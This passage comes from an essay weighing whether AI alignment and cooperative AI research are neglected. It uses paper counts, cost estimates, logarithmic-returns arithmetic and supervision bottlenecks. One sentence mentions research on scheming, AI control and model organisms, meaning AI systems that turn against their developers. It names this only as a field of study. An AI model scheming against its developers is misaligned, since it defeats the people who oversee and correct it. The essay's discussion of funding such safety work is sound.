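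Whether the fields look small depends largely on what they are compared with. The same commenter listed 400,000 people for the Apollo programme and one, Isaac Newton, for the law of universal gravitation. Another commenter suggested a comparison with work on climate change, which would make AI safety look tiny, but a third objected that official counts of "green jobs" mostly don't describe research. Lists like these also favour successes, although the first commenter's includes ITER, an international fusion experiment that began in 2006 and is still unfinished.

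One reply to the list was that a few thousand people might be enough, but that having too few would be much worse than having too many. The costs in the worked example support this up to a point. A thousand extra researchers would cost $750 million over five years, and would pay for themselves if they lowered the chance of a $100 billion disaster by just 0.75 percentage points. But the $750 million doesn't include the value of the work many of them could have done elsewhere, such as on vaccines.

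### Whether safety is still neglected

People who think AI safety is no longer neglected can now point out that it accounts for one in twelve papers at the leading conferences and has a budget above a billion dollars. Many of the leaders polled in February 2026 may agree, at least about misalignment.

Alignment research could grow a great deal and still be too small for what is at stake. If returns are logarithmic, and alignment is ten times as important as some other problem and as easy to make progress on, it should have ten times as many people. The field's growth is a stronger objection to the claim that alignment is *unusually* neglected, which was easy to defend in 2019, with nine papers, and is harder to defend now. This objection hardly affects cooperative AI in the narrow sense.

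Other critics think the counts make the field look larger than it is, because much of the work they include has little to do with severe risks. Interpretability, robustness to attack, red-teaming and safeguards account for 1,440 of the 2,328 safety papers, or 62%. Some of that work could prevent a disaster, but a company would want much of it for ordinary products. Only 48 papers are on scheming, AI control and model organisms, which deal more directly with AI systems that turn against their developers, compared with 45 on multi-agent safety. The people who classified the papers didn't score them for relevance to the most extreme risks, partly because they found that language models judged this poorly.

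Suppose the critics are right and only one in ten alignment researchers does work that bears on severe risks. The field then has 60 people instead of 600, and the middle case of the worked example, with its break-even size of 120, would call for twice as many. But if newcomers are no better at choosing topics than the people already there, only one in ten of them will help either. With logarithmic returns, the two effects cancel:

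1/60 × 1/10 = 1/600

The average newcomer therefore contributes as much as before, while someone who can reliably pick out the relevant problems contributes ten times as much. The objection is a reason to be careful about which alignment work to fund or join, but it doesn't count for or against the field as a whole. It also applies to cooperative AI.

### Whether more people would help

Alignment has plenty of applicants but too few senior researchers to supervise them. AI safety fellowships may train 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026, three or four for every person in McAleese's technical count, and many programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants. Only a few dozen people worldwide assess AI safety grants, so good proposals can also wait for review. AI agents may worsen the shortage of senior researchers, because they take over junior tasks first and raise the demand for people who can direct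 a project.

If this is right, a field can be too small for its problem and still be unable to use another thousand beginners. The most useful additions would be people who remove a bottleneck, such as research managers. A good manager doesn't have to be an outstanding researcher, and may help several others do work they couldn't have done alone. Cooperative AI is short of supervisors too.

Others think progress is limited by a lack of good ideas, and that one Newton would do more than a thousand competent researchers. Even then, the number of researchers can matter, because nobody knows in advance who will have the idea. Suppose a single insight would solve each field's main problem, and each researcher has a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding it in a given year. Alignment, with 600 people, has a 45% chance of finding its insight that year, and would have a 70% chance with 1,200. Cooperative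 AI, with 25 people, has about a 2.5% chance, and would have about a 5% chance with 50.

On these assumptions, both fields are too small if results are needed soon. But one more researcher adds only 1.8 times as much to the chance of success in cooperative AI as in alignment, because researchers in either field are unlikely to duplicate each other's discoveries. The calculation assumes that all researchers are equally likely to succeed. If only a handful of people could have the necessary insight, doubling either field would help only if it brought in one of them.
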